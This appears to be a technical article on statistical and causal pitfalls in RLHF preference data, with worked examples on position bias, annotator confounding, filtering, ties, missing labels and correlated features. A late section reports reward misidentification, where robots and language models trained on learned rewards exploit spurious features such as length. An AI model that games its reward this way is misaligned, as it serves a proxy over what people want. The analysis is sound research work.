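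½ [ σ(g + b) + σ(g − b) ]

The averaged win rate is correctly 50% when g = 0, but for small gaps its log-odds are only about (1 − D²)g, where D is the chance of choosing the first of two equally good responses minus the chance of choosing the second. If a judge picks the first one 90% of the time, D = 0.8 and the estimated gap is about 36% of the true gap. For that judge, a reward gap of 1 produces an averaged win rate of 60% instead of 73%.

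Position appears to affect people far less. If it caused the entire tilt in HelpSteer2-Preference, D would be about 0.065 and the estimated gap would shrink by less than half a percent. Randomising the order therefore removes nearly all of the problem for human annotators.

Other features of the display are harder to balance. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes an arena run by the French government, warns that a faster reply may seem more fluent or reliable, that the opening words may sway a vote disproportionately, and that some users don't read both answers. A vote may therefore reflect how a response was delivered as well as its text. If one model is always faster, random pairing can't separate the two effects, but showing both finished responses at the same time would separate them.

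*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses data from Copilot Arena, a tool that offers programmers two completions of their code. Because users may accept the first completion without looking at the second, the paper keeps only the cases where they accepted the second. These cases are better evidence that users compared the two completions, but they can't be used to estimate the share of users who prefer each one, since every remaining label favours the second.

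### Rivals that change the judgement

An annotator's judgment of a response may also depend on what appears beside it. Economists and psychologists call this a context effect, and the wrong date in the Great Fire example produces one.

*DeepHalo* (2026) models an option's appeal as the sum of an intrinsic part, a part for each rival present, and parts for combinations of rivals. In the Great Fire numbers, the annotators' choices against the short answer put the long correct answer 0.44 ahead of the long wrong one. When they compared the two long answers directly, they chose the correct one 90% of the time, which implies a gap of 2.20. If the choices against the short answer reflect intrinsic appeal alone, the remaining 1.76 comes from seeing the two long answers together.

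Such effects don't violate consistency when exactly two responses are shown, because the treatment already includes the other response. They do rule out the corollary, which gives each response a single reward regardless of what it is compared with.

With three or more responses on screen, consistency can fail, because the label for y against y' may depend on a third text that the notation leaves out. The usual models exclude this by assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing y over y' stay the same whatever else is available. *RLHF and IIA* (2023), by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, argues that people's preferences over texts violate this assumption, and considers a query with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

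Converting choices among three outputs into pairs can misstate preferences when two of the outputs are near-duplicates. The short correct answer wins 30% of the time against one long paragraph. If people also have the option of a second paragraph that differs from the first by a few words, those who like paragraphs will probably split between the two, leaving 30% for the short answer and 35% for each paragraph. An analyst who converts these choices into pairs would conclude that the short answer wins 46% of the time against either paragraph, although nobody's taste has changed. A full ranking of the three would avoid this particular error, since those who like paragraphs would place both above the short answer.

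### Choices without a settled opinion

The notation gives each annotator one label per pair, as if the answer existed before the annotator was asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that often it doesn't. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. In other cases, people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

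Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two datasets in which people give scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had scored responses to nearly identical prompts, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. They examined the 44 cases where the prompt and response were identical. One participant had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference and that 14 involved one formed on the spot. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so these counts don't measure how common inconsistency is.

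In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words, and 17% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

These inconsistencies don't simply average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. The paper's analysis reports this figure as the gap between the two halves, though its abstract presents it as the shift caused by filtering. Removing one half would move the overall mean by about half as much.

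The link between consistency and severity may also be partly an artifact of the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points. So the flipped verdicts show that the results depend on which annotators are kept, but not that those annotators are right.

Both datasets consist mainly of ratings, and a rating can change when a preference does not. A person may use only the upper half of the scale one day and the whole scale the next, yet choose the same response from a pair every time. Evidence from repeated choices is more directly relevant to preference labels, but there is much less of it. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and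 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

The stability of annotators' judgments also depends on the task. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability when annotators saw the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed. The annotators rated how similar the two responses were, a question that may have a more definite answer than which response is better.

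An annotator's choice can be informative even if it varies. Ghafouri and colleagues consider an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, and agree that this is a "quantifiable weak preference" that developers can defensibly train on. On this view, L(x; y, y') is a random draw, the pair effect averages over occasions as well as people, and the proof still holds.

Someone who favours one response with probability p, independently each time, repeats their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.8 this is 68%, the rate among the ten participants. The same rate would arise if 36% of judgements were fixed and the other 64% were coin flips. A third round of judgements wouldn't distinguish these cases, since all three choices would match in 52% of comparisons under either. With four rounds, all the choices would match in 41% of comparisons in the first case and 44% in the second,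 so telling the cases apart would require a large study. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' main reservation, that a model of noisy preferences treats a weak preference the same as no preference.

Another reservation is that choices can vary with wording or presentation order. Labelers who choose at random pull the recorded preference share towards 50%, but they rarely reverse the winner in a large sample. If labelers react to the layout in the same way, however, they can reverse the winner, and collecting more labels won't correct this.

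To test how attached people are to their choices, Wu had fifty online workers each compare 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had rejected and asked them to justify having chosen it. They raised no objection in 91% of these 200 trials. This is weaker evidence about labels than the repeated judgements, because the workers had made their choices before the swap. Some of their justifications also described the response they had originally chosen. The experiment shows that people will readily explain a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't show whether they would make the same choice again.

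Total preferences can be stable even when individual annotators are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected choices between responses, shown in random order, that place advertisements differently. It repeatedly split the data in half and estimated people's preferences from each half, and the two sets of estimates had a reliability of 0.966 or higher. High reliability rules out pure guessing as an explanation for the totals, but a bias shared by most annotators would produce equally reliable results.

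### Why no dataset covers free text

Of these conditions, positivity is the one that preference data can't satisfy in any useful sense. It may hold in theory, since a language model sampling from its full distribution gives every text some chance, but a top-p cut-off makes many texts impossible. Even without a cut-off, the chances are far too small to matter. If a model writes a 130-token response and each token had a 50% chance, the chance of drawing the same response again is about 1 in 10^39.

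Except for very short answers such as "1666.", nearly every randomly drawn pair appears only once, often with a single label. A single label can only give an estimate of 0% or 100% for the share of raters who prefer the first output. Even with five labels per pair, the standard error is about 20 percentage points when the true share is 70%.

A researcher studying one particular pair needs only that pair to have a positive chance of being sampled, and can show it to many people. With a hundred annotators, the standard error of the estimated preference rate is at most 5 percentage points. But a reward model has to score responses that don't exist yet, and no one can label those in advance.

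Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace positivity over texts with two assumptions about features of the texts, such as accuracy or length. A limited set of features must capture everything that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. The average label on observed pairs with a given combination then equals the pair effect for a new pair with the same combination. They describe these conditions as sufficient but not strictly necessary, since data from several environments may allow weaker ones.

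Random pairing guarantees neither of these assumptions. It makes each label a fair comparison of the two texts shown, but predictions about any other text depend on identifying the right features and observing them in enough different combinations.

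## Bias from who annotates and which labels are kept

Pairing outputs at random does not affect who judges which prompt, and it cannot correct the bias from removing records after seeing their labels.

### When users write the prompts they judge

Arena visitors judge answers to their own prompts, so what they want from the model affects both the question they ask and the answer they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as confounding by user-specific factors. For example, medical experts ask more medical questions than other people and probably want more technical answers.

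Suppose doctors make up 5% of an arena's users but 80% of those who ask whether two drugs are safe to take together. Given a technical answer and a plain one, 90% of doctors and 30% of other users choose the technical one. The technical answer's recorded share of votes is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78%. If all the arena's users had judged the same pair, its share would have been 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 33%. Even with random pairing and sincere votes, unconfoundedness fails because people who prefer technical answers are more likely to ask that question.

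A developer who pays annotators can break this link by assigning prompts to them at random. Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer did this, because detailed logs of which rater got which task are often missing, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

### An experiment with two objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF to measure the effect of this confounding. Its helpfulness data contains mostly ordinary requests, while its harmlessness data contains mostly attempts to provoke harmful replies, so one can almost tell from the kind of prompt which objective the label reflects.

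Siththaranjan and colleagues had already encountered this problem. Their reward models, trained on both parts of the data, learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt and scored responses to provocative prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary ones by helpfulness. To separate the objective from the kind of prompt, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective, using instructions based on those Anthropic gave its crowdworkers.

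Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these counterfactual labels to vary the strength of the confounding. A parameter ρ sets how closely the objective follows the kind of prompt. At ρ = 1, every label uses the objective that goes with its prompt, and lower values mix in labels for the other objective. They compared three reward models:

- The base model is an ordinary reward model.
- The multihead model has a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective.
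- The adversarial model adds a component that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training penalises the representation when the guess succeeds, which pushes the model towards features that don't reveal the objective.

The hard test cases are the "inconsistent" examples, where the objective doesn't match the prompt, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness. At ρ = 1, accuracy on these examples was just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as ρ fell and such examples entered the training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that causally inspired designs can make reward models more robust.

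The poor result at ρ = 1 is what we would expect when overlap fails. The training data then contain no provocative prompts with helpfulness labels, so a model that rewards helpful replies to such prompts and a model that penalises them can fit equally well. A better architecture can resolve this only by adding an assumption, such as that helpfulness looks the same on provocative and other prompts. To give a sense of scale, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels picked the more helpful response 49.5% of the time.

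The adversarial model's assumption can also make it lose information about any real differences in what people want from the two kinds of prompt. At ρ = 1, the objective and the kind of prompt are the same variable, so a representation that hides one must hide the other.

The experiment's labels are its main weakness. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the crowdworkers, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, which Siththaranjan and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. When a model learns from crowdworkers and is then scored against GPT-3.5, both the judge and the objective change, so confounding may not explain the whole shortfall. If crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 are equally noisy judges of the same underlying answer, a model that knew that answer would match GPT-3.5 about 75% of the time, so 55% is still a poor score.

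The researchers also knew which of two objectives each label reflected, and the multihead and adversarial models need this information. An arena's operator doesn't know which visitors are doctors, and visitors have far more than two objectives.

### When the people who ask are the right population

Random pairing gives the average among the people who ask x, E[L(x; y, y') | X = x]. Calling this average biased assumes that the developer wants the average over everyone, E[L(x; y, y')]. For a deployed assistant, the average among askers may well be the better target, because it predicts how often users will prefer each answer if the same people keep asking the same questions. In the drug example, 78% of the people asking prefer the technical answer. A developer who adjusted this figure to 33%, the average over everyone, would give the plain answer to users who are mostly doctors.

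The same defense applies to HH-RLHF. A reward model that scores responses to provocative prompts on harmlessness and responses to ordinary prompts on helpfulness does badly on inconsistent examples, but it's arguably close to what Anthropic wanted. It would do worse when a novelist asks how a Victorian poisoner escaped detection, because the prompt resembles the provocative ones but the right objective is probably helpfulness.

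The bias appears when a developer applies the predictions to other people or prompts. Suppose a company opens the drug-advice service to patients, and doctors fall to 20% of those asking. The share who prefer the technical answer drops to 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 42%. The preferred answer changes even though no one's taste has changed and the old labels were accurate for the old audience.

A reward model applies what it learns from some prompts to similar new ones. If doctors label nearly all the medical prompts and prefer technical answers, the model may learn to score technical answers higher on any medical question, even when a worried parent asks about a rash. In that case, we can't tell from the data whether the topic or the annotators' profession explains the preference.

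The audience can also change in response to the model. If technical answers drive other users away, doctors will cast an even larger share of the next round of votes. Technical answers will then seem to have grown more popular, but only because the people who disliked them have left.

Assigning prompts to annotators at random would recover the 33%, but an annotator judging an answer to a doctor's question would have to guess what the doctor needed. It seems better to record who is asking, where privacy allows, so that a developer can weight the separate figures for doctors and others to match any audience.

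### Filters that look at the label

Developers often discard some records before training. If they choose which to discard using only the prompt and the two texts, for example by removing near-identical responses, this is another form of unequal sampling and does not change the expected share of votes for y in any remaining pair. Discarding records based on their labels can change that share.

Let p be the true share of annotators who choose y. Suppose the developer keeps a fraction k₁ of the records in which y won and a fraction k₀ of those in which y' won. Then

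recorded log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) ) + log( k₁ / k₀ )

The filter is harmless if the two fractions are equal, however many records it removes. If k₀ is zero, every remaining record favours y, regardless of what people prefer. Meta's rule for Llama 2 has this effect because it excluded safety comparisons where the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one. The rule may produce the model Meta wants, but the remaining labels are no evidence of how often annotators prefer safe responses.

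Agreement filters are less obviously one-sided. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer y, three independent annotators judge the pair, and the developer keeps it only if all three agree. They all choose y with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and all choose y' with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. Among the unanimous results, y's share is

0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064) = 77%

Suppose three annotators each independently have a 60% chance of preferring y to y', and only unanimous pairs are kept. One annotator's vote for y is kept if the other two also choose y, which has a 36% chance, while a vote for y' has a 16% chance of being kept. This raises the log-odds of y among the kept labels from 0.41 to 1.22, exactly three times the true value. With n annotators, requiring unanimity multiplies the log-odds by n, so five annotators would turn 60% into 88%. A majority vote of three keeps every pair but still raises 60% to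 65%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, tripling the log-odds for every pair triples every reward gap but leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged. The trained policy moves further from the starting model, just as it would if the developer had divided the penalty for moving away by three. Developers tune that penalty anyway, so uniform inflation may do little harm.

Uneven filtering can also make a weaker preference look like the stronger one. Suppose a developer collects one label per pair on some prompts, but on others collects three and keeps a pair only if all three match. A 70% preference in the first group has log-odds of 0.85, while a 60% preference in the second has log-odds of 1.22 after filtering. The filter also changes the mix of pairs, because it keeps 73% of those with a true preference of 90% but only 28% of those with a true preference of 60%.

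Agreement filters are defensible when disagreement comes from mistakes. If annotators are asked which date for the Great Fire is correct, the 40% who choose the wrong one have not revealed a preference worth preserving, and the filtered share of 77% is closer to the right answer than the original 60%. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related argument about values, that researchers should ask whether annotations express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

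That argument supports removing careless or arbitrary answers, but a unanimity rule doesn't distinguish them from sincere minority answers. If 40% of people really prefer a short answer, the rule cuts their share of the remaining labels to 23%. A filter based on evidence outside the comparison, such as whether the annotator opened both responses, would be easier to defend, but the people it removes may still have different tastes from those it keeps.

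### Ties, dropped or forced

A tie is the most common label that fits neither category. HH-RLHF contains many pairs that might well be ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants help planning an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. Across ten reward models trained on the dataset, the average reward gap between the two responses was 0.0027.

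Liu and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967. If g is the reward gap, then

P(y preferred) = e^g / (e^g + θ)
P(y' preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^g)

and the remaining probability is a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. With g = 1 and θ = 2, people prefer y 57.6% of the time and y' 15.5% of the time, and call a tie 26.9% of the time.

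If the developer forces a choice and people settle ties at random, y's share is 57.6% plus half of 26.9%, or 71%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model then estimates the gap as 0.90. Liu and colleagues prove that forcing a choice this way always shrinks the estimate of a nonzero gap when ties are possible. Their formulas also imply that dropping ties inflates the estimate. y then wins 57.6 of every 73.1 remaining comparisons, or 79%, and the estimated gap is 1.31. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences in HH-RLHF, which probably had a similar effect.

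The 71% is the correct win rate if a tie counts as half a win, and the 79% is correct for people who have a preference. An analyst can go wrong by reading either figure as something else, or by combining data from projects that handled ties differently. Liu and colleagues' correction depends on the coin-flip assumption. They had no human dataset with ties to check it on and used language models to simulate the labels.

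### Labels that never arrive

Some comparisons have no label because the annotator skipped them. In their survey of causal methods, Frauen and colleagues warn that annotators may be less likely to rate difficult or long examples, and that the missing labels can distort model rankings.

The usual assumption is that labels are missing at random. This means that, among comparisons that look the same in the records, whether a label exists is unrelated to what it would have been. In their work on leaderboards, Frauen and colleagues assume this for each prompt x and pair of models j and k. Writing S = 1 when the label exists, the assumption gives

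P(j preferred to k | x) = P(j preferred to k | x, S = 1)

They also need positivity, so that every pair of models has some chance of getting a label on every kind of prompt.

If annotators skip long responses because reading them is tedious, the labels may still be missing at random. Length is visible in the text, so the analyst can compare pairs of similar length, although the dataset will contain too few long pairs. If annotators skip a comparison because they dislike the response that others prefer, the labels are missing not at random. The analyst can't tell from the remaining labels which kind of skipping occurred.

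Suppose 1,000 users see outputs y and y', and 600 of them prefer y. The people who prefer y feel strongly, so 40% of them vote, compared with 20% of those who prefer y'. The arena records 240 votes for y and 80 for y', so y's share is 75% instead of 60%. A population in which 75% preferred y and both groups voted at the same rate could produce the same records.

Without further assumptions, the 320 votes show only that y's true share is between 24%, if all 680 silent users preferred y', and 92%, if they all preferred y. An analyst can narrow this range with a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. If neither side is more than twice as likely to vote as the other, the true share is between 60% and 86%, so a majority still prefers y. Frauen and colleagues' survey recommends this kind of analysis for preference data, along with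 partial identification, which reports a range instead of a single estimate. The narrower range can be calculated from the votes and a defensible limit on the selection, while the wider one also requires a count of the people who saw the pair and didn't vote.

The problem is worse when the only labels are actions such as copying a response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good conversational reply. In their model, a copy occurs only when the user likes the response and is also inclined to act, so

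P(copy) = P(like) × P(act)

Users who don't copy a response may dislike it, or like it and do nothing. The method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate the chance of liking and another to estimate the chance of acting, and uses both estimates to divide the users who don't copy into groups. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct.

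A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users like the response and half of those copy it, or that half like it and 60% of those copy it. The copy rate gives only the product of these two factors, so separating them requires outside information or an assumption about how each varies. Wang and colleagues report that ImplicitRM learns accurate reward models, but they tested it on datasets with known labels, some of which they hid according to a rule they chose. We don't yet know whether it separates the two factors equally well when real users decide what to copy.

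### Instruments and interventions

With an instrumental variable, researchers can learn about selection without knowing everyone's motives. Such a variable changes who gives a label, is unrelated to people's tastes, and has no other influence on the label. A randomised reward for voting could serve as one. Suppose the arena offers this reward to another 1,000 users with the same tastes, and 80% of those who prefer y and 70% of the rest now vote. Of the 760 votes, 480 (63%) favour y.

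The drop from 75% to 63% is evidence that the voters in the unpaid group were unusual, since the extra 440 voters split only 55% to 45% in favour of y. The range with no further assumptions also shrinks, from 24–92% to 48–72%. But this reading assumes that the reward changes only whether people vote. If it attracts people who click at random to collect it, their votes will also pull the share towards 50%, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

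A similar design could address confounding that arises through prompts. A service could suggest randomly chosen questions on its opening screen, then compare the judgements of people who received different suggestions. The results would apply to people who take up such suggestions, who may differ from people who arrive with their own questions.

Frauen and colleagues' survey cites Xia and colleagues' 2024 proposal as an instrumental-variable method for removing confounding bias during alignment. It uses the reward model as the instrument and aims to counter biases that a language model picks up from its pretraining data and prompts. This doesn't solve the problem of selected labels, because a reward model trained on those labels inherits the selection and so is not independent of the tastes of the people who chose to vote.

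More recently, *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines bias in the user's own judgement. It models a user who repeatedly chooses among options, each with an unknown probability of success, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some of those results. Suppose a user correctly registers 80% of successes but mistakes 10% of failures for successes. An option that works 90% of the time then seems to work 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of the time, and the user behaves like an unbiased person whose option works 73% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if these error rates stay constant, the two cases cannot be told apart from the user's choices, however many are observed.

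An observer who can intervene may be better able to tell whether a user is biased. Biechy and colleagues propose making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user lowers their opinion of it and moves on, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts results that contradict a strong belief, keeps choosing it. They prove that a finite run of failures can separate these two users to any desired accuracy if the user's initial belief is strong enough. The test can fail to detect fixed misperceptions. For example, a user who never mistakes a failure for a success sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

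The evidence so far consists of proofs, simulations and experiments with a small language model. An important difference from preference labelling is that the user in Biechy and colleagues' setting learns after each choice whether it worked, whereas an annotator comparing two texts usually does not. The closest equivalent would be for a chat service to give some users deliberately bad answers and track whether they kept choosing the same kind of response, a test few developers would want to run on medical questions.

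## Telling apart the effects of correlated response features

A preference label records which response won, but two responses nearly always differ in several ways. If annotators choose a long, accurate answer with bullet points over a short, vague paragraph, they may have wanted the accuracy, the length or the bullet points, and the label would be the same in each case. Asking another thousand annotators about the same pair would make the estimate of the pair effect very precise but would not help identify the effect of any one feature.

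Survey researchers call such features "aliased". *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) discusses an experiment that changed the ethnicity of an immigrant in a news story by altering only his face, name and country of origin. Readers may associate each of these with a different education, language or religion, so the experiment can't show which of these traits affected opinions.

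### Predicting choices from features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's answer to the endless variety of texts, mentioned earlier, is to describe each text by a limited set of features. Some belong to the prompt alone, such as its topic or the kind of task. Others belong to the response, and many of these make sense only in light of the prompt, such as whether the response is correct or follows the instructions. The researchers call the features latent because the dataset doesn't list them. They call their two assumptions latent sufficiency, meaning that the features capture everything that affects the reward, and latent overlap, meaning that every combination of features of the prompt and the two responses can appear. From these, together with consistency and unconfoundedness, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that

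E[L(x; y, y')] = E[ L | prompt features of x, features of y, features of y' ]

The proof is the earlier one for whole texts, applied to features instead.

The right-hand side can be computed without any judgments of y or y'. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people would prefer a paragraph on the Lisbon earthquake to the bare answer "1755." If length and correctness are the only features that matter, the developer can predict this by averaging the labels from other date questions where annotators compared a long correct answer with a short correct one. If annotators also dislike pompous writing, and the Lisbon paragraph is pompous, the prediction will be too high.

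Prompt features matter only when they change what people want from a response. Otherwise they add the same amount to both responses' rewards and cancel out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. A model that ignored the type of task would learn a compromise level of conciseness that suits neither.

Latent overlap is a much weaker assumption than overlap for whole texts, but it's still hard to satisfy. With only ten yes-or-no features, a pair of responses can have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, before we count any prompt features. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would provide little more than one label per combination, even if they were spread evenly. A reward model therefore has to rely on some regularity, for example that accuracy adds about the same amount to the reward whatever the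 response's length. It also has to learn the features themselves, since nobody supplies a complete list.

### When two features move together

Suppose the reward gap between two responses is a·d₁ + b·d₂, where d₁ is their difference in length, d₂ is their difference in accuracy, and a and b are the weights people give to each. If the longer response is always the more accurate one, and by the same amount on a common scale, then d₁ = d₂ = d and the gap is

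(a + b)·d

The labels now depend only on the sum of the weights. Suppose the long, accurate response wins 73% of the time when d = 1, which implies a + b = 1. Weights of 0.2 for length and 0.8 for accuracy fit perfectly, but so do 0.8 and 0.2, or even 1.5 and −0.5. These weights give different predictions for a long, inaccurate response against a short, accurate one, where the gap is a − b. The long one would win 35% of the time with the first set of weights, 65% with the second and 88% with the third. More labels on the same kind of pair would not help us choose between them, however many we collected.

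Real features rarely have a perfect correlation. With an imperfect one, we can estimate both weights, but less precisely. If we scale both differences to a variance of 1 and treat the probability of a choice as a linear function of them, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to

1 / ( n(1 − ρ²) )

where n is the number of labels and ρ is the correlation between d₁ and d₂. Compared with uncorrelated features, the variance is 1.7 times as large at ρ = 0.63, 5.3 times as large at ρ = 0.9 and 50 times as large at ρ = 0.99. To get back the lost precision, a developer would need to multiply the number of labels by the same factor.

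If two features have effects a and b and correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated sum, a + b, is proportional to 2/(1 + ρ), and the variance of the estimated difference, a − b, is proportional to 2/(1 − ρ). As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the first expression falls from 2 to about 1.05, while the second rises from 2 to 20. A model trained on correlated data therefore learns to rank pairs quite well when one response is better on both features, but badly when each response is better on one.

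### An experiment with known weights

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, whose responses come with scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They ignored the original preferences and computed each label from a reward of their own:

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

The response with the higher reward won, and a coin flip settled ties. The experiment then used training sets of 15,000 pairs, selected so that the two score differences had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reward model was trained without the scores, using only the labels and the texts, which the language model Llama 3 8B had converted into lists of numbers.

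Each model was tested on two sets of new pairs. The first had the same correlation as the model's training set. The second, called the shifted test, contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which gave a correlation of −0.8. The table also shows the share of training pairs in which the features conflict, which is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π if the score differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ.

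| Training correlation | Training pairs with features in conflict (approximate) | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 points on the shifted test. A developer who checked the model only on held-out pairs from the same source would see little sign of a problem.

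The training correlation explains only part of the gap between the two tests. The gap is 9.8 points at ρ = 0.9, but it is already 4.8 points at ρ = 0, where the features are uncorrelated, because the shifted test is harder. If one response leads by two points on both truthfulness and instruction-following, its reward is higher by 2. If it leads by two on truthfulness and trails by two on instruction-following, the rewards differ by only 1, and a smaller difference is presumably harder to detect from the text. The fall down the last column therefore measures the correlation's effect better than the gap does.

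Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this is a "statistical issue" and not a failure of identification. Even at ρ = 0.9, the features conflict in roughly one training pair in seven. A larger dataset would contain more of these pairs, and with unlimited data a flexible enough model could recover the right weights. In the most extreme setting of their HH-RLHF experiment, by contrast, overlap failed completely.

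However, the variance formula alone can't account for the drop. If the researchers had given the model the two scores, 15,000 labels would have been plenty, with a standard error for each weight of about one percentage point of choice probability, even at ρ = 0.9. It was probably harder for the model to learn from the texts that truthfulness and instruction-following are separate. Pairs in which they conflict are the clearest evidence of that, and these pairs become rare as the correlation rises.

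The labels follow an exact formula, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people care about truthfulness. It does use a realistic range of correlations. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two features is 0.63, even though the responses come from a deliberately varied pool of models.

### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) had reported the same failure in simulated robots. The researchers trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between robot movements, with labels computed from a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

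| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from in front, so this distance and the spoon's signed position (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) decreased together. The reward model learned to give higher rewards to lower signed positions. It ranked the examples correctly, but its reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

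Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward has a low test error but produces bad behaviour when a policy is trained to maximise it. The learned reward itself was at fault. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while the good one scored 124. In the reaching task, the robot did much better when the researchers removed features irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles.

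Training a policy makes the problem worse because it changes which combinations of features appear. When a language model is rewarded for both length and accuracy, length is usually easier to increase. Its responses then become longer without becoming more accurate, and the reward model is soon scoring long, inaccurate responses, which were rare in its training data.

### Randomising the features

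Survey researchers avoid aliasing by building the items themselves. In the conjoint experiments described earlier, they draw each profile's attributes at random. Marketing researchers have used such designs to study products since the early 1970s, and Hainmueller and colleagues worked out what researchers can infer about causes from them.

One of their experiments asked 311 people to choose between imaginary presidential candidates, six pairs each. The profiles listed eight attributes, including religion, income, age and military service, with 186,624 possible combinations. Respondents saw 3,732 profiles, at most 2% of those possible, so the researchers could not estimate a win rate for each combination, but they could still compare win rates by attribute. They drew each attribute independently, so rich candidates were no more likely than poor ones to be veterans or to have gone to college,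 except by chance. A difference in how often rich and poor candidates won therefore reflected income.

The quantity this comparison estimates is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, the conjoint estimand described at the start. For a yes-or-no feature k it is

AMCE = Σ m(c) · [ P(win | k present, c) − P(win | k absent, c) ]

where c stands for all the other features of the item and of its rival, and m(c) is the weight given to that combination. Hainmueller and colleagues explain it as a calculation in three steps. Take a rich candidate and an otherwise identical poor one, and find the difference in their chances against the same opponent. Repeat this for every other combination of attributes. Then average the differences, weighting each combination by how often it occurs.

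When the attributes are independent, the AMCE equals the plain difference between the two win shares. Molitor and colleagues point out that this doesn't require preferences to be linear or additive. An analyst needs no Bradley-Terry model or theory of how people decide. The design assumes that earlier choices don't affect later ones and that the order of the profiles doesn't matter, and researchers can check both assumptions against the data.

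Text is harder to randomise than a list of attributes. Some combinations of features make no sense, such as bullet points in an answer that consists only of "1666", and others are rare, such as an answer that is both complete and very brief. Hainmueller and colleagues faced a similar problem in an experiment on immigration, and excluded profiles of doctors and research scientists without at least two years of college. An AMCE can then average only over combinations of the other features that are possible both with and without the feature being studied. For responses, a developer would have to write or rewrite texts to have the chosen features, and changing one feature might also change others.

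### Opposite average effects from the same preferences

Randomisation does not remove the need to choose the weights m(c). Suppose adding bullet points raises a long answer's chance of winning by 0.3, because they make it easier to scan, and lowers a short answer's chance by 0.1, because they look fussy. If half the answers are long, the average effect is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = +0.10

If a tenth are long, it is

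0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.06

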